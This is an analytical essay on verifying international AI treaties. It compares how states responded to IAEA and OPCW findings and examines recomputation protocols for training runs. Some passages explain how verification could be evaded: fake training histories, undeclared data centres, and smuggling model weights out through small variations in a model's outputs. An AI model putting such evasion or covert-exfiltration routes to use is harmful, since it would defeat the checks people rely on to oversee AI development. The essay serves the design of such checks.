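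The destruction of declared chemical weapons caused even less argument about facts. The OPCW has verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes since 1997. Eight states had declared these weapons, according to India's chemical weapons authority, the NACWC. The United States destroyed the last one, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky in July 2023. Russia and the United States, which had owned more than nine-tenths of the total, let international inspectors watch them dismantle their arsenals on their own soil.

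These numbers are good evidence that states tolerate inspection and seldom dispute measurements, but poor evidence of how states respond to adverse findings, because no government has a reason to dispute a report that clears it. The OPCW's total includes Syria's declared weapons, although Syria had hidden others. The five nuclear-weapon states open only selected facilities to the IAEA, so the lack of disputes with the United States or China reveals little about how either would respond to an adverse finding.

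A better comparison uses only the adverse findings. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay 2015) reviews eight states that came under suspicion between 1991 and 2015. Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria resisted the inspectors for years. Romania, Libya, South Korea and Egypt admitted undeclared work or helped to correct the record. About half the states therefore accepted the findings, far more than one would expect from Douma and Iran, though Findlay notes that the handling of every case was politically controversial.

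In Romania, a new government exposed what its communist predecessor had done, and Syria has since taken a similar path. *Syria, IAEA agree on steps to resolve outstanding safeguards issues* (Hadawe, 2026) reports that the two agreed in August 2026 on practical steps to settle the open questions. The agency dropped Syria's non-compliance from its agenda the next month, and *Syria says IAEA decision closes 15-year safeguards file* (Fares, 2026) reports that the Syrian government was satisfied.

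The real rate of acceptance is probably higher than half, because the agency settles many small discrepancies with governments confidentially. Findlay urged it to publish its full annual report on how states perform, which would let outsiders count these cases.

### What South Korea had done

South Korea admitted its violations only after years of denial. In November 1997, inspectors found two particles of irradiated uranium with traces of plutonium in samples from a research reactor in Seoul, which South Korea's declarations could not explain. The technique was new, so the agency was cautious. When it raised the matter in December 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge separating any plutonium. New samples confirmed the result in October 2003, and South Korea admitted the plutonium experiment in March 2004.

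South Korea disclosed its enrichment work in much the same way. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), inspectors asked in December 2002 and again in April 2003 to visit a laser laboratory at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. South Korea refused both times. In March 2004 it let them in but would not allow sampling, and maintained that the laser programme used no nuclear material. On 23 August 2004 it told the agency that scientists there had enriched uranium.

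| Undeclared activity | When | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–81 | 700 g of uranium oxide used; the product was barely enriched |
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | About 0.7 g of plutonium in the irradiated fuel; South Korea thought less than 0.04 g ended up in the solution |
| Production of uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kg of natural uranium |
| Laser enrichment | 2000 | 0.2 g of uranium, enriched to 10% on average and up to 77% |

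The amounts were tiny. At 10% enrichment, 0.2 grams of uranium contains about 0.02 grams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. But 77% enrichment is close to weapons grade, and the two routes to a bomb are enrichment and plutonium separation.

South Korea confessed when it did because it expected the inspectors to find out anyway. Kang, Suzuki and Hayes explain in *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* (2004) that the country had ratified an additional protocol in February. The protocol gave it 180 days to file a wider declaration and allowed inspectors to take samples at the institute. The scientists realised that they could no longer hide the work, and told their own ministry in June. The episode suggests that a credible threat of detection can lead a state to confess after years of polite questions have failed.

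The South Korean government said it had known nothing of the experiments, and in the first weeks it avoided conceding that it had broken its safeguards agreement. After that it cooperated well. Inspectors interviewed the scientists, took samples, sealed the dismantled equipment and received corrected accounts. However, the August declaration had left out some of the uranium conversion, which the inspectors discovered themselves. Nobody could confirm how much the metal laboratories had produced, because South Korea had demolished them in 1994, and officials said that no operating records of the plutonium experiment survived.

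### Why the Board did not declare non-compliance

On 26 November 2004 the Board of Governors closed its discussion without a resolution. In a statement published by the IAEA (2004), the chair called South Korea's failure to report the activities a matter "of serious concern". The chair also noted that the quantities were not significant, that nothing indicated the experiments had continued, and that South Korea had taken corrective action. The statement did not include the word "non-compliance".

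These are sensible reasons for leniency, but they don't show that South Korea had complied. Goldschmidt (2009) argues in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that failing to declare nuclear material over many years is non-compliance whatever the amount, and that the Board's decision was "motivated at least in part by political considerations". He points out that the IAEA's reports on Iran and Libya described breaches of the obligation to comply, while its report on South Korea listed failures to report.

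Politics around Iran may have influenced the outcome too. Inter Press Service linked the mild report on South Korea to the talks that Britain, France and Germany were then holding with Iran about suspending enrichment. Referring South Korea to the Security Council would have set a precedent for Iran. Iran has some grounds for seeing a double standard, since South Korea had also denied nuclear work and refused access. But the difference in treatment was partly deserved, because Iran's secret programme was much larger and South Korea made the scientists and equipment available within weeks of its admission.

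South Korea therefore accepted a set of facts, but the Board never tested whether it would have accepted a formal finding of non-compliance. Libya did accept such a finding. It admitted to a secret weapons programme in December 2003 and gave inspectors free access. In March 2004 the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only", while praising its cooperation. The United States began lifting sanctions the next month, Goldschmidt notes. Libya had already decided to trade its programme for better relations, so the finding did it almost no harm and confirmed that it was doing what it had promised.

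### Iraq, 2002–2003

In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which the United States had pushed for. It gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and inspectors the right to go anywhere. The IAEA looked for nuclear work, and a UN commission under Hans Blix looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, told the UN Security Council that after 218 inspections at 141 sites his staff had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States suspected that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for centrifuges, but ElBaradei said that the tubes fitted a rocket programme and that nothing showed Iraq wanted them for centrifuges. He also addressed the American suspicion that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, saying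 that the documents describing a purchase were forgeries.

The United States invaded less than two weeks later. Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the agency had a history of underestimating Iraq. His claim was self-serving, but the agency did have that history. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that safeguards in the 1980s concentrated on declared facilities, and that Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections. The inspectors' far greater powers by 2003 are a good answer to Cheney's objection. Washington also had a fair point about the other weapons, because Blix had not cleared Iraq of those and had asked for a few more months to resolve the open questions.

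The inspectors turned out to be right about the nuclear programme. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country with full access and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it.

Washington did not seriously defend the Niger documents once the IAEA had shown they were crude fakes, because anyone could check the names and dates in them. It kept arguing about the aluminum tubes, where the evidence left more room for expert opinion. Conceding the forgery did not affect the decision to invade, since the administration had other reasons for war and thought it could do without the documents.

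### The Iran deal and the American withdrawal

The 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran's uranium stockpile at 300 kilograms and its enrichment at 3.67% for 15 years, and the IAEA checked both. Resolution 2231, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, terminated the earlier UN sanctions as soon as the Security Council received a favourable report from the agency on Iran's first steps, which it did in January 2016.

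The agency then reported repeatedly that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. But twice in 2016 it measured slightly more heavy water (a liquid used in some reactors) than the 130 tonnes the deal allowed, and Iran sent the surplus abroad. This is a small example of an accused state accepting an adverse finding, in a case where the number was precise, the remedy was easy, and nobody asked Iran to confess to anything.

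The Trump administration at first accepted the IAEA's reports, and certified to Congress in April and July 2017 that Iran was complying with the nuclear deal. In October it refused to certify again, arguing that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up. When Trump withdrew on 8 May 2018, he argued that Iran could comply fully and still get close to a bomb, because the main limits would expire. He also objected that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. The next day the IAEA confirmed again that Iran was implementing its commitments.

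Inspectors could not settle much of this argument. A measurement of 290 kilograms shows that Iran has stayed below 300, but it can't show whether 300 was the right limit or whether 15 years was long enough. When the administration complained that inspectors could not freely visit military sites, however, it was questioning whether the agency could know that Iran was complying.

But the expiry dates were a weak reason to withdraw, because leaving in practice ended the limits that Trump said would expire too soon. Iran exceeded the stockpile cap in July 2019, more than a decade before it was due to lapse. Iran had also learned that good reports from the inspectors would not preserve the benefits it had bargained for, which probably made later cooperation harder to justify in Tehran.

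### Comparing the cases

| Case | Accused state's power and allies | Cost of accepting the finding | Question for the inspectors | Who wanted the check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2004 | Ally of the United States | Low: embarrassment | Precise | Seoul had ratified wider inspection rights | Accused admitted the facts |
| Libya, 2004 | Weak and isolated | Very low: relief from sanctions was on offer | Broad, with free access | Libya invited the inspectors | Accused accepted a formal finding |
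| Syria, over Douma | Weak, but Russia protected it | High: an admission of a war crime | Fairly precise | Neither Syria nor Russia wanted an attribution | Accused rejected the finding |
| Iran, 2025 | Regional power; Russia and China voted for it | High: two decades of denials, and possible sanctions | Precise about particles, less so about their purpose | Iran had accepted safeguards in 1974 but not this inquiry | Accused rejected the finding |
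| Iraq, 2003 | Weak and isolated | High for the accuser: part of its case for war | Broad | The accuser had pushed for the inspections | Accuser rejected the clearance |
| Iran deal, 2018 | Regional power; Europe, Russia and China defended the deal | Low for the accuser, which had certified compliance itself | Precise limits | The accuser had negotiated the checks | Accuser largely accepted the finding and left anyway |

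The accused states' responses fit best with how much they stood to lose. Those that accepted findings expected to lose little, and those that rejected them had much to lose. Having a powerful ally does not by itself predict that a state will reject findings, since South Korea had one and accepted them. How far the ally will go to protect the state may matter more. Russia vetoed investigations on Syria's behalf, whereas the United States did not stop the IAEA from investigating South Korea.

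The United States pressed for the inspections in Iraq and helped design those in Iran, but it still acted against both governments. Its role in setting up the inspections made surprisingly little difference, contrary to the hope that a government will respect a referee it helped appoint. However, the administration that left the Iran deal was not the one that had negotiated it, and an AI treaty would also have to survive elections.

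Six cases cannot establish any of this. Even with only two values each, four features make 16 combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them. The features also overlap, because a state accused of something grave will usually face both serious consequences and a question that is hard to settle. The consequences a state expected are especially hard to judge afterwards. South Korea's admission looks low-risk today because the Board was lenient, but Seoul could not be sure of that in August 2004. The United States was also the accuser both in Iraq and in the Iran deal, so those two cases may reflect American power or particular presidents more than how accusers behave in general.

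### A referee who clears a rival's training run

Most writing about an AI referee worries about the state that loses. A ruling that clears a state has to convince its rival, and a simple calculation shows why that can be hard. Let p be the accuser's estimate, before the check, that the other side is cheating, and let d be the chance that the check would catch a cheat. If the check never accuses an innocent state, the accuser's estimate after a clean result should be

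p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

An accuser who starts out 90% sure of cheating and thinks the check catches half of all cheats should still put the chance of cheating at 82% after a clean report. If the accuser thinks the check catches 95%, the figure falls to 31%. Cheney's remark about the agency's history was in effect a claim that its checks caught few cheats. A clean report can therefore reassure a neutral government but barely change a suspicious one's view, even if both reason well.

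Recomputing a declared training step could make d very high, but d is zero for a run in an undeclared data centre, so the accuser's estimate of that risk would not change. The IAEA handles the equivalent problem by comparing a state's reports with the information inspectors collect and with other sources. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) credits this practice with making the agency effective. A ruling on one training step would need similar support from other evidence before it could calm a rival's wider suspicions.

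The 2018 withdrawal points to a risk that better verification would not reduce. Suppose a treaty limits the number of operations in a training run, and better algorithms then let developers build a much stronger model within the limit. The referee would correctly clear the run, but a rival state might leave the treaty because the limit no longer protected it. Negotiators could lower this risk by scheduling regular reviews of the limits, where a government unhappy with the terms could ask to change them instead of disputing compliance.

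Favourable findings still helped the accused state keep other governments on its side, though they did not protect it from the accuser. In 2003 Washington could not get enough votes in the Security Council for a resolution authorising war, and several governments cited the progress of inspections as their reason for refusing. In 2018 Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China stayed in the Iran deal. A treaty could add some protection by fixing in advance what happens when a referee clears a training run, for example that the complaint lapses and the developer may continue training at once. Resolution 2231 worked this way for UN sanctions, but it could not do so for American sanctions, which Washington controlled and restored in 2018.

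## How much of a training dispute recomputation can settle

The main reason to think a state would find a ruling on a training step harder to deny than the Douma finding is that both governments could repeat the calculation behind the ruling. This argument works well when two parties ran the same program on the same data and got different answers, but few disputes between rival states would start that way.

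### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Refereed delegation was a solution for customers who pay someone else to run a computation that is too large for them to repeat. The customer can hire two contractors, and if their answers differ, a referee with a small computer works out which is wrong. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes the standard method. If two computations start in the same state and end in different ones, there must be a first step at which they differ. The referee finds that step by repeatedly halving the range of steps in dispute, and then carries out only that step. Several blockchain projects already settle disputes this way.

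Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted the method to AI training. The parties first agree on the program, the initial parameters and the training data. The protocol then has four stages:

1. During training, each party saves checkpoints at regular intervals. A checkpoint holds the parameters and the other numbers that the update rule needs. Each party sends the referee a hash of every checkpoint, which commits it to the contents.
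2. The referee compares the two lists and finds the last hash on which the parties agree. Both parties re-run only the stretch after it, with checkpoints closer together, and they repeat this until a single training step remains.
3. Each party splits that step into its operators (basic calculations such as a matrix multiplication) and hashes the inputs and outputs of each one. The referee finds the first operator on which the two records differ.
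4. Both parties reveal their records for that operator, and the referee decides who is wrong.

In the last stage, the referee often doesn't have to calculate anything. If the parties disagree about which operator belongs at that point, the referee checks the program they agreed on. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to its source, either the checkpoint or an earlier operator. The referee has to do the calculation only if they agree on the operator and the inputs but report different outputs. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

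A party cannot easily change its account partway through a dispute. Each checkpoint's hash is the top of a Merkle tree, which starts from the operator records and combines their hashes in pairs until one remains. If the party later altered a record, its records would no longer match the hash it had already sent. The party can also use the tree to prove that one record belongs to the checkpoint without revealing the others.

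### A run of 100,000 steps

Suppose two parties each train a model for 100,000 steps and end up with different parameters. In each round of comparison, they divide the disputed steps into 20 intervals.

| Round | Steps in dispute | Length of each interval | Steps each party re-runs for this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 5,000 | None; the checkpoints date from training |
| 2 | 5,000 | 250 | 5,000 |
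| 3 | 250 | 12 or 13 | 250 |
| 4 | 12 or 13 | 1 | 12 or 13 |

Four rounds are enough, whereas halving would take 17. Each party re-runs at most 5,263 steps, or about 5.3% of the training. In general, with N intervals per round, the share is close to

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

which is 1/19 for N = 20. With 100 intervals it falls to about 1%, but the parties have to store more. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Arun and colleagues put the storage at a few hundred gigabytes for 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes for 100. The messages to the referee are tiny by comparison. Each party sends fewer than 80 hashes of 32 bytes, about 2.5 kilobytes in all.

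If the original run took 90 days, the re-runs would take about five days on the same machines. By comparison, the OPCW took almost five years to name the air force that attacked Douma.

The protocol guarantees that if at least one of the two parties is honest, the referee will accept that party's result. If both cheated in different ways, the referee still exposes one of them but accepts the other's wrong answer. Arun and colleagues worry that commercial contractors might collude or share a faulty data centre. Rival governments have little reason to collude, so they are more likely than contractors to meet the condition that at least one party is honest. The guarantee is expensive because somebody has to repeat the whole training run.

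### Why honest computers disagree

The referee compares hashes, and a hash changes completely if a single digit of the data changes. The protocol therefore works only if honest parties get exactly the same numbers, which ordinary AI hardware does not ensure.

Computers store most of the numbers used in training in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits. A 32-bit number has about seven. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are eight apart, so the computer has to round anything in between. The order of an addition can then change the answer:

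(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

In the second line, the exact value of the bracket is −99,999,999, which the computer rounds back to −100,000,000, so the 1 is lost. Both machines have correctly followed the standard rules of rounding.

An AI chip adds up numbers by dividing them among thousands of small processing units, and different chips divide them differently. Chips also differ in whether they round once or twice when they multiply and add, how they treat numbers very close to zero, and how they generate random numbers. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that even a correct computation may therefore not exactly match an auditor's repetition of it. This problem would arise between the United States and China, which use different chips. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the probabilities that language models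 assign to words and found this kind of variation on three Nvidia processors and Huawei's Ascend 910.

Without a remedy for rounding differences, an accused government could plausibly blame rounding for the mismatch behind almost any ruling against it, and it would sometimes be right. Russia made a similar complaint about Douma when two laboratories got different results from the same samples.

### Exact agreement, at a price

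One remedy is to make every machine add numbers in the same order. Arun and colleagues wrote a library of operators, RepOps, which runs parts of a calculation in parallel only where their order doesn't affect the result, and runs the rest in a fixed sequence. With RepOps, training a model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer on one Nvidia data-centre chip and 374% longer on an older, smaller one. Their version supported only 32-bit arithmetic on a single chip, whereas developers train large models on thousands of chips.

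Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) have since removed the single-chip limit in *OPEN-1B*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 chips for about a month, fixing the arithmetic, the order of the data and the order of communication between chips. Anyone can replay a step on one ordinary computer and get exactly the same hashes. The computer does each chip's share of the work in turn and adds the results in the order the cluster used. The run processed 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of about 4.7 million, or roughly 85,000 steps, close to the example above.

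Exactness slowed training considerably. On the same 48 chips, standard software processed about five times as many tokens per second. The released run also hashed the model after every step, which widened the gap to almost seven times, although Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate most of the time hashing adds. The whole run took about 4 × 10^21 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A run of 10^26 operations would be about 25,000 times larger, and no government is likely to accept a fivefold slowdown at that scale just to make disputes easier to settle.

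A less demanding option is to replay the step on the same type of chip with the same software, because much of the variation comes from differences between machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the research organisation RAND, notes that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure. To do this, the referee would need chips of the type the accused state used and a reason to trust them.

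Rival governments may also disagree about whose library the referee should run. Donaghy and colleagues call RepOps proprietary, and it belongs to their company, Gensyn. The governments would want to inspect every line of it or write their own versions to a common specification. They could test those versions against each other before any dispute arose.

### Accepting small differences

The other remedy allows results to differ slightly. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) keeps the narrowing procedure but replaces exact equality with a tolerance for each operator. Models then run on ordinary software, and the deterministic settings the system needs slowed one language model by only 0.3%.

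When a dispute reaches a single operator, TAO can apply two tests. The cheap one uses a mathematical limit on rounding error. For a sum of n numbers, the computed result ŝ differs from the true sum s by at most

|ŝ − s| ≤ γ · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

and u is the largest relative error of one rounding, about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers. A result outside the limit is certainly wrong. But the limit can be very loose. For the three numbers in the example above it comes to about 24, so a cheat could report 20 instead of 1 and pass.

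Results that pass the first test go through a tighter one. Before the system goes into use, its operators run the model on several types of chip, record how far honest results differ, and set thresholds at three times those differences to leave a margin. In a dispute, a committee repeats the operation and votes on whether the claimed result falls within the thresholds. Yao and colleagues attacked the system by nudging intermediate values to change a model's final answer. No attack succeeded under the measured thresholds on the three models they tested. Under the mathematical limit alone, even in a tighter, probabilistic form, up to 2.4% of attacks succeeded against the largest model. The measured thresholds produced no false accusations in tests on 1,000 honest inputs.

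These results are good, but they concern finished models producing outputs. Yao and colleagues only sketch how the method would extend to training, where each step starts from the result of the one before. Two honest runs could diverge over thousands of steps, and a cheat might be able to accumulate many errors that are each small enough to pass the check. The method also requires new measurements for new chips, and the tests used only Nvidia hardware.

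The committee would cause more trouble between states than between companies. TAO assumes that most committee members are honest. A government that lost by four votes to three could claim, as Russia and Iran did in their own cases, that the result reflected who was voting. Exact recomputation avoids this, so it is the better choice wherever the parties have the resources for it. If they have to allow a tolerance, they should agree on the thresholds and on every committee member before the first dispute.

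### When only one state has the data

Verde assumes that both parties ran the same program, which a rival state normally can't do. If the United States suspected that a Chinese training run had broken a treaty, it would not have the training data or parameters to repeat the run, and China would not hand them over. There would then be no second list of hashes to compare with China's. Donaghy and colleagues avoided this problem by publishing everything, which neither government would do with its best model.

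Several proposals try to replace the missing party. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running parts of a declared training run in a data centre that both sides trust, but they call such infrastructure "a tall order". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how such a data centre might work. Its computers would re-run randomly chosen segments of the training and report whether the results matched. The inspecting state would supply and guard the computers, so it would know that they calculated correctly. To keep its data inside, the inspected state would guard the outer room and control everything that left it.

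Random checks are much cheaper than a second full run. If a fraction p of the steps is false and the inspectors check k steps at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If inspectors recompute 3,200 randomly chosen steps, they have a 96% chance of catching a state that falsified one step in a thousand. In a run of 100,000 steps, this means repeating 3.2% of the work. But if the state falsified only ten of those steps, the chance falls to about 27%. Sampling is therefore well suited to enforcing a limit on the size of training runs, where a worthwhile violation would involve many steps, but poorly suited to finding a few forbidden examples in the data.

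Recomputation in the sealed facility also requires some assurance that the material it receives is what the data centre processed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspecting state, which can later demand the original data behind any of them for replay in the sealed facility. The design does not require the two governments to trust the same processor. Passive optical splitters give each side a copy of the relevant signals, so the inspected state can see that only hashes leave, and the inspecting state can check that nobody has altered them. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs.

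This comes closest to what two hostile governments would need, but nobody has yet built the full device. It monitors traffic at the edge of the data centre, so it can make a secret model hard to take out but can't directly stop anyone from training one inside. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, small unpredictable variations in a model's answers could carry about 40 megabits of hidden data per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. More exact replay would lower that rate, which gives rival states a second reason to invest in reproducible arithmetic.

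Secure hardware might replace the guarded room. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes an enclave, a protected area of a chip that produces a signed statement of which software it is running. Each party checks the statement for itself before sending any data. Ansari judges that such hardware currently suits small checks on one chip better than certifying a full training run, so it might suit a check of a single disputed operation. But the signatures depend on secrets that the manufacturer put into the chip, so China would have to trust American firms such as Intel or AMD. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in those two companies' security technologies in 2024.

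Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need for a second party, since a developer could prove that a training step was correct without revealing the data, but they are currently far too slow. Arun and colleagues cite about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small network with 125 million parameters. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

Refereed delegation might still be useful inside a sealed facility. Each government could bring its own computer and replay the same segment of training on it. If the results disagreed, the Verde procedure would identify the operation that caused the disagreement. Each government would then need to trust only its own machine, and the inspected state's data would never leave the building. Both governments would still have to guard the facility. This arrangement is an inference from the published protocols.

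Harack and colleagues classify rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. That seems fair for declared runs, because most of the parts needed now exist at a small scale but nobody has combined them.

### The objections from Syria and Iran

If the technology works and a referee rules against a state, the state could try the objections that Russia, Syria and Iran raised.

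| Earlier objection | Counterpart in a training dispute | Does it survive recomputation? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories got different results from the same Douma samples | Two honest computers disagree | No, if the parties fixed the arithmetic beforehand; partly, if they allowed a tolerance |
| The engineering depended on disputed assumptions | The referee relied on expert judgement | No, for a declared step |
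| Outsiders could not check the evidence | Outsiders cannot see the data or parameters | Partly |
| The chain of custody had gaps | The committed data are not the data used | Yes, though commitments narrow it |
| Saboteurs planted the uranium | Intruders altered the run or stole the key that signs the commitments | Yes |
| The evidence came from an enemy | A rival's spies prompted the accusation | No, for a declared run; yes, for a hidden one |
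| The inspectors found no diversion | Nobody has found an undeclared run | Yes |
| The IAEA Board closed the matter in 2015 | The accuser reopens an old run | Yes, unless the treaty sets a time limit |
| The investigators had no mandate | The referee exceeded its powers | Yes |
| The vote was political | Governments chose the rule or the penalty to suit themselves | Yes |

Recomputation is best at settling disputes over how to interpret the evidence, because anyone with the inputs can repeat the disputed operation. Arun and colleagues estimate that even the largest operator in a typical language model can be split into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of input. A 50-megabyte piece is 0.005% of a one-terabyte model. An accused state could therefore publish the disputed piece, and any country could use the Merkle tree to confirm that it belonged to the committed run. The OPCW never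 gave outside chemists a comparable chance to check its Douma results. The treaty would have to limit how often a rival could demand such a release, because 20,000 of them could in principle expose the whole model.

The custody objection is harder to answer. A commitment proves that nobody has changed the data since the state committed to it, but the state could have committed to false data from the start. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes whether the declared program produces the declared result from whether the state really made the model that way. Re-running a segment checks only the first. For example, a state could declare "training" code that copies finished parameters hidden in the data, and every recomputed step would match even though no training had taken place.

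Inspectors have partial defences against a false training history. They can require a random starting point and a random order for the data, which spoils most attempts to construct one in advance. They can also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the examples it was just trained on, as a real one would have. Researchers have tried these methods in only a few experiments, and a random order is impossible when the model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning. A government that disputed a ruling on these grounds would be raising a real technical question that experts would have to debate.

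A wrong result does not prove cheating either, since stray radiation or faulty parts can cause memory errors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites studies that put the rate at up to about thirty errors per billion hours of a device's operation. At that rate, a run using 100,000 chips for three months, or about 216 million hours of operation, could contain six errors, though error-correcting memory would reduce the number. The referee should ask about a single mismatch and repeat the calculation, and should accuse the state only if there is a pattern of mismatches in its favour. Sabotage is harder to rule out, because recomputation can show that a step is wrong but not who altered it. As in Iran, the state's behaviour would matter, including whether it had kept its logs and let others examine them.

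### Runs that nobody declared

The largest gap in recomputation is undeclared training runs, because they leave a referee with nothing to recompute. Inspectors need other methods to find these runs, and those methods again require expert judgement.

One of them is compute accounting, which compares the work that chips could have done with the work the state has declared. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and sensors show them working for 1,000 hours, or 10 million chip-hours in total. The state declares one run of 1.3 × 10^25 operations, and the referee confirms it. If the chips worked at 40% of their maximum speed, the declared run would have taken about 9 million chip-hours. The remaining million would be enough for a secret run of 1.4 × 10^24 operations, which is above the limit of 10^24 in the treaty text from the Machine Intelligence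 Research Institute. If the chips worked at 50%, the declared run would have taken only 7.2 million chip-hours, and the secret run could have been more than three times as large.

The result depends heavily on the efficiency estimate. Real efficiency ranges from less than 1% to around 90%, depending on the hardware and the task, and an accused state could always say that its engineers had done a poor job. The argument would resemble the one over Henderson's choice of 500 metres as the lowest drop height at Douma. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on a minimum efficiency for declared runs, which would rule out bad engineering as an excuse.

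Accounting also covers only known data centres. Inspectors would have to find hidden ones by tracking chips from the factory, interviewing staff, protecting whistleblowers and using intelligence. Cankaya and colleagues' design does not cover hidden clusters. A state accused of running one could raise almost every objection that Iran raised.

### Rules and penalties

Recomputation cannot show whether a treaty set the right limit or whether the referee had the authority to examine a step. A treaty can reduce disputes about authority by listing the exact operations the referee may perform.

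Experience with blockchains may make recomputation look more persuasive than it is, because a ruling there can be enforced without the loser accepting it. In the system that Yao and colleagues built, both sides pay a deposit in advance and a program automatically takes the loser's. In their model, if checks catch 5% of cheating and almost never punish an honest party, the penalty, and so the deposit, must exceed about 20 times what cheating saves. A state that hoped to gain a lasting military lead could hardly post a deposit of that size, and no program could collect it, so the state's government would still have to choose to comply.

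*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends responding gradually to unclear findings, first by requesting clarification and then by investigating the site or organisation concerned more closely. This would suit a mismatch that might be a hardware fault. The parties would have to agree separately on what should follow a confirmed violation.

### A trial between parties who distrust each other

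Existing tests show that the calculations work, but they provide very little evidence about whether the losing party would accept the result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls for pilot programmes and for outside experts to try to break the systems. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could produce a basic demonstration in a few months with one server, one monitoring device and one verification server. Testing acceptance would require more than that, most importantly two parties with something to lose.

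An American and a Chinese laboratory would be suitable participants, and security specialists from both governments would try to defeat the system. Each laboratory would train models about the size of OPEN-1B on data it kept secret, and a sealed facility would replay the disputed segments. Using chips from different countries would make the test realistic. Donaghy and colleagues list Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors as supported hardware, but not Huawei's AI chips. The organisers would therefore have to extend the software or replay the Chinese laboratory's steps on ordinary processors.

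An outside body would secretly draw lots to decide which runs would break the rules, for example by exceeding the size limit or using forbidden data, so it would know the right answer in every case. Before each ruling, both laboratories would write down what evidence would convince them, making it harder to invent new objections afterwards. The loser would have to admit the violation publicly and stop a commercially valuable project for a fixed period. The organisers would also record whether the accuser withdrew its complaint when the referee cleared the other side.

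The computing cost is modest. A run like OPEN-1B takes about 34,000 chip-hours, or about $68,000 at $2 an hour, so 30 runs would cost about $2 million before staff and security. If a laboratory accepted all 30 of 30 rulings against it, its true rejection rate could still be as high as about 10%, with 95% confidence. That figure would also apply only to stakes like those in the trial, and a government facing the loss of its most important AI project might behave quite differently.

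The most useful cases would be those where the losing laboratory believed it was innocent. If both laboratories consented in advance, the outside body could secretly alter a few steps of an honest run and let the referee find them. The laboratory would then face a correct finding that it did not expect and could not explain, and Iran says it could neither expect nor explain the finding at Turquzabad. The laboratory's response would show whether it trusted the calculation more than its own staff's account of the run.
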